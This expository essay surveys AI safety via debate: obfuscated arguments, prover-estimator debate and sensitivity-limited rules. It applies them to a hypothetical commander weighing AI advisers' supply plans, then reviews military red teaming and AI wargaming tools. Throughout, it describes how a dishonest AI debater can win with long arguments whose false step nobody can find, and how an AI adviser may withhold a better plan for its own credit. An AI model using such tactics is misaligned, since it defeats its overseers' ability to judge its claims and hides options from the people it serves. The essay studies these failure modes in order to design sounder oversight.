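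This is a good remedy for omissions the rival knows about, because an adviser can now lose a debate for what it left out. But the extra question still compares the two answers the debaters are defending. If the organiser has told Adviser Two to defend the night convoy, mentioning the corridor won't help it win.

Barnes and colleagues also noticed that the honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack the dishonest side's argument than when it had a case of its own. They therefore had both sides present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's. Adviser Two should likewise present the corridor as a full plan from the start, rather than just criticizing the convoy.

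### Faults that neither side can find

These repairs work best when the honest debater knows what is wrong with the other side's argument. One rule, which Barnes described to Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview, relied on this by making a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to debate next. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one would keep losing points without finding a mistake.

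The team then came across arguments whose mistakes neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and three conditions hold:

- A small number of false steps make the whole argument invalid.
- There are so many steps that an untargeted search would probably miss the false ones.
- Neither debater knows which steps are false.

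The honest side can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe. The honest side believed this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

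The problem also undermines the earlier example of counting primes, in which Alice overstates a total and Bob keeps pointing to the half of the range that contains the error. Bob can do this only if he knows the true count for each half. If both sides can only estimate the counts for large ranges, Alice can spread her error evenly between the halves and Bob has to guess. If she overstates the total by eight, Bob's range contains about one error after three splits, but after ten splits it has only about a 0.8% chance of containing one. The proof that debate can settle such questions avoided this difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power.

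### Why a sound argument looks the same

A judge can't reject every argument that one side suspects of a hidden fault, because a dishonest debater can voice the same suspicion about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors, which neither can find.

The honest debater applies a quick test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater replies that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake, though it can't say where.

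The judge now has two arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong somewhere. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example by dividing all the possible factors into many ranges. A dishonest debater can claim that each range contains no factor, and at most two of those claims will be false. The opponent would have to check every range to be sure of finding a false claim.

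Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone for long. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. Real disputes are harder when the honest side can't show that its opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. For every physics question they were studying, they thought they could build obfuscated arguments that a judge could not distinguish from honest ones.

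### How to build one against the corridor

In their recipe, a debater who has to defend a conclusion picks a related claim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and give the conclusion real support. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the conclusion, and supports each of those statements in the same way.

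Suppose the corridor would work, but Adviser One wants to show that it wouldn't. Adviser One might say that the enemy's command can't restrain a militia along the route, and that no corridor can hold unless the command restrains that militia. At least one of these statements must be false. But if neither adviser knows how much control the command has, neither knows which statement to attack.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a claim with a 50% chance of being true. The argument has two steps:

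$$A, \quad A \Rightarrow F$$

If *A* is true, the second step is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first step is false and the second counts as true, since in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Either way, exactly one step is false. By choosing later claims carefully, the debater can keep exactly one step false however many times the steps are split. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

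Now suppose Adviser Two has named the corridor, and the commander agrees it would be worth 80 if it worked. Adviser One replies with a 1,000-step argument that the corridor is infeasible, but one step is false. The commander has time to check 20 steps and picks them at random, so the chance of finding the false one is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

A sound case would pass the same check every time, so passing it is hardly any evidence. If the commander thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the case was sound, the probability afterwards is

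$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 50.5\%$$

If a failed corridor is worth nothing, its expected value has fallen from 40 to 39.6, so the commander orders the road convoy, which is worth 40. The margin is small only because of the numbers chosen, and a commander initially more inclined to believe Adviser One would reject the corridor by a wider one. The town gets the convoy even though Adviser Two found the missing option and explained why it is valuable.

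Adviser Two can't do much better than the commander at finding the false step. If it knew where the step was, it could lead the commander there in about ten rounds by halving the argument each time. If it has to guess which half to pursue each round, its chance of reaching the false step is about one in a thousand.

Asking the advisers how confident they are in each step doesn't help much. If a case has 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole case has only a 37% chance. If each step has a 99.999% chance, that rises to 99%. The commander can't tell these two levels of reliability apart by reading a step.

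Judges also make mistakes. A commander who wrongly faults 1% of sound steps would, after checking 20 steps, think they had found an error in about 18% of sound cases, which is nine times the chance of catching the real one. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their honest arguments. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

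### A bad plan with a long defence

A rival can use the same method to defeat a good plan. Suppose Adviser One honestly recommends the corridor. Adviser Two gains only if it wins, so it proposes landing supplies on the river in flying boats and argues in 1,000 steps that this would be worth 95. The river is too shallow, so one step is false and the plan would deliver nothing. Adviser One suspects an error but can't find it. If the commander believes Adviser Two, the town loses 80 points, twice what it lost when Adviser One left the corridor off its list.

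The commander therefore needs a rule for handling long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. Accepting them lets false objections and bad plans win. Rejecting them prevents this but also means turning down good plans, such as the corridor, that take a long argument to defend.

Some debate protocols designed in response accept this loss. The one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate (2025)* rejects a correct argument if the only practical ways of breaking it down are too fragile. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates planned by Anthropic and New York University in which the judge could leave a question undecided if neither side made a convincing case. That makes sense in training, where the system can move on to another question. But when a town is running out of food, an undecided debate probably means the staff sends the road convoy it was already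 preparing.

### Which arguments debate can still settle

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a fault when there is one. A short argument can meet this standard because someone can check most of it. A long argument can meet it if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are false. If Adviser One's conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps were false, then checking 20 random steps of a wrong argument would expose a false one at least 88% of the time.

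In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that says most of the 99 published papers on a question support its claim. If it says that 50 do, one misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and checking one of those 50 at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it. If it says that two thirds do, about a quarter of those must be misdescribed for the majority to be false. Each random check then has about a 25% chance of exposing a mistake, and ten checks would expose at least one about 94% of the time. Li and colleagues recommend being very suspicious of any argument that depends on human judgement at every step and could be overturned by changing one piece of evidence.

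The commander could ask Adviser Two for several independent signs that the enemy would honour a corridor, such as a message from the enemy commander, a recent prisoner exchange and an earlier truce that held. If one turned out to be wrong, the others would still support the claim. But a single failure could still stop the plan. If all six local leaders have to consent, more evidence about five of them can't make up for a refusal by the sixth.

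Barnes and Christiano think that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust debate's conclusions only on questions in a complexity class called MA. These are questions where one side can write out a proof of manageable length and a judge who makes some random choices can check it with high reliability. This is much less than the original hope that debate could settle every question in PSPACE.

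They believe many important decisions can't be justified this way. Experts are often rightly confident in an answer because of experience that they can't turn into an argument a layperson could check step by step. A liaison officer who has negotiated with the enemy for years might correctly expect the corridor to hold and still lose the debate.

### Spotting such arguments or refusing to hear them

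One objection is that people may be able to recognise obfuscated arguments. In the discussion below Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggested that the honest side could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy, but can't easily prove that to a judge who has solved none.

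A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful, because an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error thinly over many steps without contradicting itself. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult with most subjects, and perhaps judges could learn when to expect it. Nobody has settled this. Barnes told Filan that her team had become pessimistic after writing and examining several such arguments, but had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can build them at will. In more recent work, Buhl and colleagues still call obfuscated arguments the primary way that debate could fail to match a full check of the argument.

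A more practical objection is that the judge could insist on short arguments. Another reader proposed that each side write out its whole case in language the judge understands. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. The team agreed that this was close to how debate might run in practice, but said it would work only for cases short enough to write out in full.

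A strict limit would also hurt the honest side. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics puzzles from a popular book, and each had around 30 parts when less than half complete. An argument about a relief operation could easily need more parts. Still, a page limit seems worthwhile for a commander who has to decide today, provided it applies equally to the cases for and against the corridor. Adviser One would then have to state its strongest objection in a form that Adviser Two and the staff could check.

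When choosing between plans, the commander may also have a test that doesn't require anyone to find the false step. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant argued that milder obfuscation is common in any task that involves finding the best of something. A system can offer the best answer it has found so far even when it can predict that more work would probably turn up a better one. In most such cases, a rival with more time or computing power can win by finding that better answer. The commander could therefore run the debate twice, giving Adviser Two more computing power the first time and Adviser One more the second time. If the winning plan changes, the result depends on which side could search longer, and the commander has a reason to keep looking before sending the trucks.

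## Debate rules designed for arguments that cannot be checked in full

Since 2023, theorists have designed debate rules that let a judge settle some long arguments by checking only a small part of each. In the three main designs, one side defends a claim and the other opposes it. Suppose Adviser One claims that the negotiated corridor is infeasible and Adviser Two opposes the claim. Adviser One's argument is far too long for the commander to check.

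### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dealt with cases where the honest side can carry out all the reasoning it defends. The basic version has three steps:

1. Adviser One writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Adviser Two points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, Adviser Two wins. Otherwise Adviser One wins.

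The commander makes one judgement, however long the argument is. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than the reasoning itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails under the model's assumption that both AI systems can predict what a person would say about any single step, because Adviser Two can go through the steps until it reaches the false one.

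People often disagree about a step in an argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the rules that uses probabilities. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. The system must give the probability that a person would agree, such as 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

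This version works well only if small shifts in the individual judgements can't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. If moving every judgement by one percentage point moves the conclusion by at most *K* points, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², but not with the length of the argument. Even when *K* = 1, the published rules require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the work grows but not for estimating how many raters to hire.

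The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to look at when one side writes out a calculation and the other points to an error. For a calculation with *m* steps, the answer is at most

$$\log_2 m + 3$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to locate the disputed step, and the other three bits are the step's claimed result and the two values it depends on. A billion steps would need about 33 bits. In the commander's terms, this is like reading "page 412, line 7", then that line and the two lines it relies on. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Nobody yet knows whether it holds for debaters with limited computing power or for real language models.

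Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the full argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow it. If the system takes 1,000 steps and a person would need each one broken into 1,000 smaller ones, the full version has a million steps. Writing out only the short version and expanding one step that Adviser Two picks would take 2,000 steps in total, but obfuscated arguments can then succeed again, because Adviser Two may not know which of the 1,000 short steps is wrong.

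*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to fix this by testing whether a debater knows what it claims to know. If the dispute is about the hidden prime factors of a large number, the opponent can multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product. If the copy bluffs, the opponent can prove it wrong. But the researchers found problems for which nobody can build such a test question. Adviser Two faces the same limit, because it can't create a second militia whose loyalties it already knows. The researchers also didn't know how to show in general that a test question is as hard as the real one.

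### Putting a probability on each claim

In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed rules under which the opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the fault. Here, Adviser One is the prover and Adviser Two, the opponent, is the estimator.

1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
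3. The prover picks one whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two sides repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points in each round if the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier ones and the prover predicted the direction of the mismatch. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the new probabilities.

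Suppose Adviser One's case consists of ten claims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither adviser knows which. Adviser Two can give each claim a 90% chance and the conclusion no chance at all. These numbers fit together, because it expects exactly one of the ten to be false. Adviser One now has to show that one of the numbers is wrong. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim turns out to be true and loses 0.9 when it turns out to be false. On average it gains

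$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Adviser Two lost under the older rules if it couldn't find the false claim. Under these rules, Adviser One must find a mistake in Adviser Two's estimates to gain anything.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. If the advisers swap roles, Adviser Two defends the corridor, which needs the consent of six local leaders, all of whom have agreed. Adviser One could give each consent a five-in-six chance and the corridor no chance. Each consent estimate would be only 17 percentage points too low, but the corridor estimate would be completely wrong.

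The rules therefore protect an honest prover only if its case is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The case has stability *s* if

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le s\,\varepsilon$$

A low *s* means a sturdy case. If all of a case's claims must hold, *s* is the number of claims, which is 6 for the corridor. The paper's own example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, *s* is 4.

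To protect honest provers, the rules make each round worth *s* times as much as the one before. This keeps the honest prover ahead, but by a margin that shrinks quickly. With *d* rounds of splitting, its guaranteed score is 1/*s*<sup>*d*+1</sup> of what is at stake at the end. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for *s* = 4 and one part in a trillion for a chain of 1,000 claims at each level, which is far too small for training to detect.

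By the theorem, if the prover can answer every claim and its cases are stable, well-trained debaters will answer all but a small share of questions correctly. If its cases aren't stable, an honest estimator can still keep a dishonest prover's score low, so the authors write that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety.

This guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computing rises about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so splits have to stay small. The proof shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure that builds the strategy uses the true answers. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

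Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the rules in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the discussion below it, Irving added that the estimator needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover, as two copies of one model would have. A stronger or very different model could move the argument to points its opponent can't understand. This requirement conflicts with the advice to choose advisers with different blind spots. A commander may want to use different models to propose plans and similar models to check them.

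Beth Barnes, whose team had run into obfuscated arguments in its physics debates, praised the technical work in the same discussion but thought it shouldn't change anyone's view of the problem much. In her view, a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones among them. She didn't think the new rules solved her team's original examples. The rules also exclude any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought most people worried about obfuscated arguments had reason to change their view, unless they already knew that the problem was only about accepting honest arguments.

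Barnes's point matters more to a commander, because rejecting a sound case for the corridor can leave the town with half the supplies it could have had. She did see some hope in practice, since the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built sturdier cases from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable case exists whenever the truth has enough independent evidence. But they ask whether a human judge can tell that the evidence is independent. In the commander's case, three reports of the enemy's good faith might all come from one intercepted call.

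Another reader asked what happens if judges are consistently biased, such as by rating every gloomy claim as improbable. Irving replied that this could undermine the reasoning before the debate rules mattered. An officer who thinks all negotiations are hopeless would cause the same problem under any of these designs.

### Rejecting a case that is too sensitive

Li and colleagues simplified the opponent's job further in October 2026. Their rules have four steps:

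1. Adviser One splits its claim into smaller claims and marks each one true or false. The two sides have agreed beforehand how the marks combine into a conclusion, for example by majority.
2. Adviser Two calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the marks. If the figure is above an agreed limit, Adviser One loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Adviser Two picks one of the smaller claims at random, with better odds for those that matter more, and Adviser One has to defend its mark by splitting that claim in turn.
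4. At the bottom, a person judges the one claim that remains. Adviser One wins if its mark matches the person's verdict.

To calculate the sensitivity, Adviser Two gives each claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the claims that meets this condition, and it equals the stability *s* in prover-estimator debate. Adviser Two then picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, the false marks have a total weight of at least 1, so the chance of picking one is at least 1/*s*.

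In the earlier example of the 99 published papers, suppose Adviser One marks 66 as supporting the claim. At least 17 of those marks would have to be false to remove the majority, so each mark gets a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. This matches the chance of a random check exposing a false mark when there is no majority, which is roughly one in four. If Adviser One marks only 50 papers, a single error is enough to remove the majority, so each mark has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. Under a limit of 10, Adviser One would then lose without any papers being checked, even if all 50 marks were right.

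Debate saves more checking when an argument has more levels. If each paper's mark rests on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a wrong conclusion. About 300 runs, each ending with one human judgement, would catch it 99% of the time. That many judgements is reasonable for training an AI system but still a lot for a commander with a day to decide.

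These rules work for the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but the guarantee is stronger. It applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. Adviser Two only has to understand how the argument is structured, not which claims are false or how likely they are to be false. Adviser One still has to know whether each of its claims is true, and a sound but fragile case still loses.

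### Why better rules alone cannot go further

Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules could do much better with the same information. If the argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least *s*, a checker that wants to be wrong with a probability of at most *e* must ask at least

$$(1 - 2e)\,s^d$$

questions about how a person would judge individual claims. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, that is 58 questions. The count includes questions that Adviser Two answers for itself by predicting the judge, and the limit applies even if Adviser Two is honest and can see the whole argument.

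The proof starts from the fact that a checker with few questions must leave most of the argument unchecked. At each level, some set of errors would overturn the conclusion, but a single question has at most a 1 in *s* chance of hitting one of them, where *s* is the sensitivity. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that chance falls to at most 1 in 64. If the argument contains exactly those errors, the checker will probably ask about other claims, get the same answers as it would for a sound argument, and reach the same verdict.

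Changing the order of speeches or the scoring doesn't help, because the debaters would still learn about human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. Li and colleagues say that going further would require giving debaters another way to learn about it. They find it implausible that debaters could read the judge's mind like computer code, but they leave open whether some milder change could work. They also wonder whether the opponent's own ability to solve the problem could help.

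The limit also depends on the argument, since a different argument for the same conclusion may be less sensitive. An adviser with a fragile case can therefore still look for better evidence. If its 1,000-step argument about the militia fails, Adviser One could ask the enemy's command whether they would accept a corridor.

The commander may not need a second adviser to check a sturdy argument, meaning one whose result holds even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed ways to check a single AI system's work in such cases. If the result survives errors in 1% of the judgements, the judge has to check on the order of 100 of them. The researchers present this as a way to avoid debate's assumptions that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Their method needs an exact description of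 the calculation before checking starts, which a staff argument about a corridor doesn't have. Still, it suggests that when an argument is sturdy, a rival adviser is mainly useful for proposing other plans.

### A first attempt with real language models

All these theorems assume that the debaters play well, but training may not produce debaters that do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate. The questions were about passages that often ran to several thousand words, and larger models judged the claims at the end of each debate. They trained the estimator on every batch of debates and the prover on every fifth batch.

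Training barely changed the prover, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage. The final verdicts were also noisy and only weakly related to the truth, so the prover had little to learn from. This fits later theoretical work by Lechner and colleagues, in which unreliable verdicts may do disproportionate damage to learning through debate.

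Guan and Hou argue that these failures are structural, not a result of the experiment's small scale. That is hard to accept, because they tried nothing larger and list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory its objective is to minimise the prover's score. They never planted a hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. They don't regard the experiment as a refutation of the theory, but it does show that a model won't necessarily learn to follow incentives that are good in theory.

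### When an objection to a plan is too sensitive

Suppose the commander uses Li and colleagues' rules anyway, with a sensitivity limit of 10. Adviser One argues in 1,000 steps that the corridor is infeasible, and the conclusion depends on every step. The argument's sensitivity is therefore 1,000, which exceeds the limit, so Adviser Two wins by showing that a single error would invalidate the argument. It doesn't have to find the error, which it couldn't do under the older rules.

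A sturdier objection would pass. Adviser One might say that nine of the last twelve truces with this enemy collapsed, after both sides had agreed that a majority of failures would rule out a corridor. At least three of the nine reports would have to be false to remove the majority, so the sensitivity is 3 and each random check has at least a one-in-three chance of exposing a false conclusion. An objection that five local leaders have refused is sturdier still if any one refusal is enough to rule out the corridor. That objection is wrong only if all five reported refusals are false, so checking any one of them would expose the error.

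This favors the side arguing against a plan, which needs to show only one obstacle, while the other side must show that every requirement is met. The case for the corridor requires six consents and has a sensitivity of 6. With a limit of 4, it would lose as too fragile, even though the commander could settle the matter by contacting six people. The limit should therefore depend on how many checks the commander can make, and a short list of requirements is worth checking in full.

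When an objection loses for being too sensitive, that doesn't show that the corridor will work, because true claims with fragile arguments also lose. A commander who gave the corridor a 50% chance before hearing the objection has no reason to raise that estimate after the objection loses. At 50%, the corridor is worth 40, the same as the road convoy, so Adviser Two still has to supply evidence in the corridor's favour.

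The two sides also have to agree before the debate on how the smaller claims combine, which is rarely explicit in military arguments. For the corridor, a staff could write down in advance which refusals would make it unworkable and how many broken truces would be too many.

### Why nobody has to name the corridor

Each of these designs helps the judge decide whether a given claim is true. If the claim is only that the road convoy will reach the town, the judge can decide correctly even if no one mentions the corridor.

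Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to the commander's problem with a version of doubly-efficient debate in which an AI system proposes its own plan and then argues that it will work. They consider problems of this kind arguably the most important for safety. But the rules require only a plan that passes the check, and the road convoy passes. The theorem also assumes that the honest side starts with a working plan, so it does not show how to find one.

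The commander could choose a harder claim, such as "no feasible plan is worth more than 40". If there are 1,000 possible plans, the claim is true only if all 1,000 comparisons hold, so one better plan would overturn it. Its sensitivity is 1,000, unless Adviser One has a general reason that rules out many plans at once. If the limit is 10, Adviser One loses. The commander then knows that Adviser One hasn't shown its list to be complete, but Adviser Two can win without having thought of the corridor.

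The problem could be even worse if Adviser One wrote the list of 1,000 plans itself, because all 1,000 comparisons might be true only because the list leaves out the corridor. The rules require the smaller claims to settle the original one, so the judge should reject an incomplete list, but somebody would first have to notice that a plan was missing.

Anyone who has a plan worth more than 40 can easily defend the opposite claim, that such a plan exists, by presenting it. The commander could therefore put that claim to both advisers and reward whichever one produces such a plan. The debate rules would then help check the corridor's six consents, once an adviser had thought of asking for them.

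## Opposing advocates in a military planning staff

The fifth premise is that the procedure leaves room and time for the option. A reward for producing a better plan achieves nothing if the staff gives no one a chance to propose one or has no time left to turn it into orders. Armies already have several ways of challenging a plan before a commander approves it, and most of these have started to involve AI.

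### How staffs challenge a plan

In a staff wargame, officers take each course of action on the list and play out their own side's move, the enemy's likely reaction and their side's reply. They may find that the road convoy needs more escorts or a second route, and change the plan. But the game starts from the listed plans, so a new one comes up only if a player happens to think of it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) separates two roles that people often confuse. A red cell takes an adversary's viewpoint and predicts what it would do. A red team challenges its own side's plans and assumptions. The ministry lists six uses for red teaming, including stress-testing a plan and identifying "different options and alternatives", so proposing the corridor would fall within a red team's role.

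One of the ministry's examples resembles the supply problem. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War found, among other failings, that Britain had not exhausted the peaceful alternatives. The ministry thinks red teaming could have led to a better outcome, though this is a hindsight judgement about a single case.

NATO (2023) includes devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B analysis among its techniques for challenging a view. In Team A/Team B analysis, two teams argue for rival positions, so it is the closest military equivalent of an assigned-side debate. It shares that format's weakness, because neither team has to look for a third position.

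### What the AI tools add

Many of the AI systems in recent military exercises and training proposals play the enemy. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) proposes AI-generated adversaries for training officers, because a realistic human opponent requires experienced people, long preparation and constant attention from instructors. A practitioner writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that language models can now play a "decent (not perfect)" red cell, and that their biggest advantage is that they can run a scenario thousands of times under different conditions.

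An opponent like this could defeat the road convoy a thousand times without suggesting a corridor, although so many defeats would at least give the commander a reason to look for another option. It could help more directly if the commander could ask what it would accept in return for letting food through. That requires a game that allows talks, and the reliability of the answer depends on how accurately the game simulates the enemy.

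Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), comes closer to what the commander needs. DIU's 2024 request to industry asked for AI that would help with "generating options", wargame courses of action against likely enemy moves, and compare their advantages and risks (quoted in DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*). In March 2025, DIU gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, which would also use technology from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). DIU said the system's AI agents would "refine proposed courses of action" (The Washington Times, 2025).

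The request covered both adding options and testing them, but descriptions of early use are mostly about testing. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), an official at US Indo-Pacific Command said the command was using a language model for "courses-of-action assessment". An IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes agents that critique war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners have neglected. Such a critique can find a weakness in the road convoy without revealing that a corridor is missing from the options.

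Scale AI also says that its agents collaborate and fuse their separate analyses into one view for the planners, whereas opposing advocates present separate, competing cases. If only one agent suggests a corridor, fusing the analyses could remove that suggestion, much as a majority vote would.

| Method | What it does | Can it add an option? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wargame | Plays out each listed plan | Only if a player thinks of one |
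| Red cell, human or AI | Acts as the enemy | Not directly |
| Devil's advocate | Attacks the preferred plan | Not required to |
| Red team | Challenges plans and assumptions | Yes, if the commander asks for alternatives |
| Thunderforge | Drafts, wargames and compares plans | Yes, by design |

It is unclear whether any of the AI tools has proposed a good plan that its human users had missed. Scale AI itself writes that AI wargaming has so far produced "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine.

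### A procedure for the supply example

A commander could build a better procedure from the research on advocates, critics and delegated choice. Most of the steps below have some evidence or theory behind them, but nobody has tested the whole procedure. The commander begins by asking which plan would best supply the town, and promises credit only to the adviser whose plan wins.

1. Each adviser drafts up to three plans without seeing the other's. The advisers are different models and start with different files. This serves the second premise, that an advocate can find the option, because an adviser that reads a rival's list first may inherit its framing.
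2. A staff officer merges the lists. The officer combines plans that differ only in detail, such as a dawn convoy and a dusk convoy, but keeps any distinct plan that only one adviser proposed. This also serves the second premise, since a find is useless if somebody deletes it.
3. Both advisers receive the merged list and all the files. Each may then nominate one unlisted plan before any argument starts. This serves the first premise, that an advocate gains by naming the option, and the fifth.
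4. Each adviser explains briefly why it left out each of its rival's plans. This serves the third premise, that the judge can recognise the better option, by giving the commander specific reasons to check.
5. The commander questions both advisers and accepts no case or objection longer than a page. This serves the third premise and the fourth, that recognition survives a long counter-argument.
6. If anyone thinks of another plan before the commander signs the order, the comparison reopens, and the proposer can still earn the credit. This serves the fifth premise.

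Suppose Adviser One submits its usual three plans, the road convoy, the night convoy and waiting, while Adviser Two submits the night convoy, the river route and the airlift. The merged list has five plans, and the best is the airlift, worth 60. As before, Adviser One gains 10 if the commander adopts its road convoy, 3 if he or she adopts its corridor, and nothing if a rival's plan wins. The airlift now beats the road convoy, so Adviser One does best to nominate the corridor.

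In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, the prospect of a rival changed the first adviser's behaviour only a little. In step 3, Adviser One doesn't have to guess what a rival might offer, because the airlift is already on the list.

Adviser One could instead attack the airlift and hope to win with the road convoy. If it thinks this has more than a 30% chance of working, the gamble is worth more to it than the 3 points for the corridor, and the corridor stays hidden. The page limit in step 5 also helps step 3 because it makes the airlift harder to defeat with an argument that nobody can check.

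In step 4, Adviser One has to explain why it didn't list the airlift. If it blames enemy air defences, the commander can check that against the latest intelligence report. It could also say that it never considered an airlift, which is easy to claim and may be true. A staff officer can check that claim against the system's saved drafts. An adviser that keeps failing to consider the best plan needs replacing whatever the reason.

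If neither adviser knows that talks are possible and nobody on the staff thinks of them, the procedure can't help and the commander gets the airlift.

### Time and the number of plans

The most obvious objection is that a commander under pressure has no time for six steps. Garinet and Murphy write that officers should aim for timely, effective decisions instead of a single best solution, because waiting for complete information in combat can be fatal. The UK Ministry of Defence shifted its handbook's emphasis away from formal red teams partly because they take a long time to form. The ministry also notes that the more deliberate techniques can take several hours.

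The AI advisers add little to the delay, since the tools in the Air Force's trial drafted plans in under a minute. Most of the time is spent reading and asking questions. Suppose the commander spends 15 minutes on each of six plans and an hour on questions, and the staff needs half an hour to merge the lists. If each hour of delay lowers the value of any plan by 5 points, these three hours lower it by 15. The procedure then breaks even with ordering the road convoy immediately if it has a 37.5% chance of replacing the convoy with the corridor, because 37.5% of the 40-point gain is 15.

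The staff can reduce the delay by loading trucks while the advisers argue. AI may also save time earlier in planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of Scale AI's promotional material, says that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis comes before the staff develops courses of action, so the staff could spend the saved time comparing them. But the summary identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization", and Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the same figure to planning time in general. A commander shouldn't rely on the figure until somebody publishes the test.

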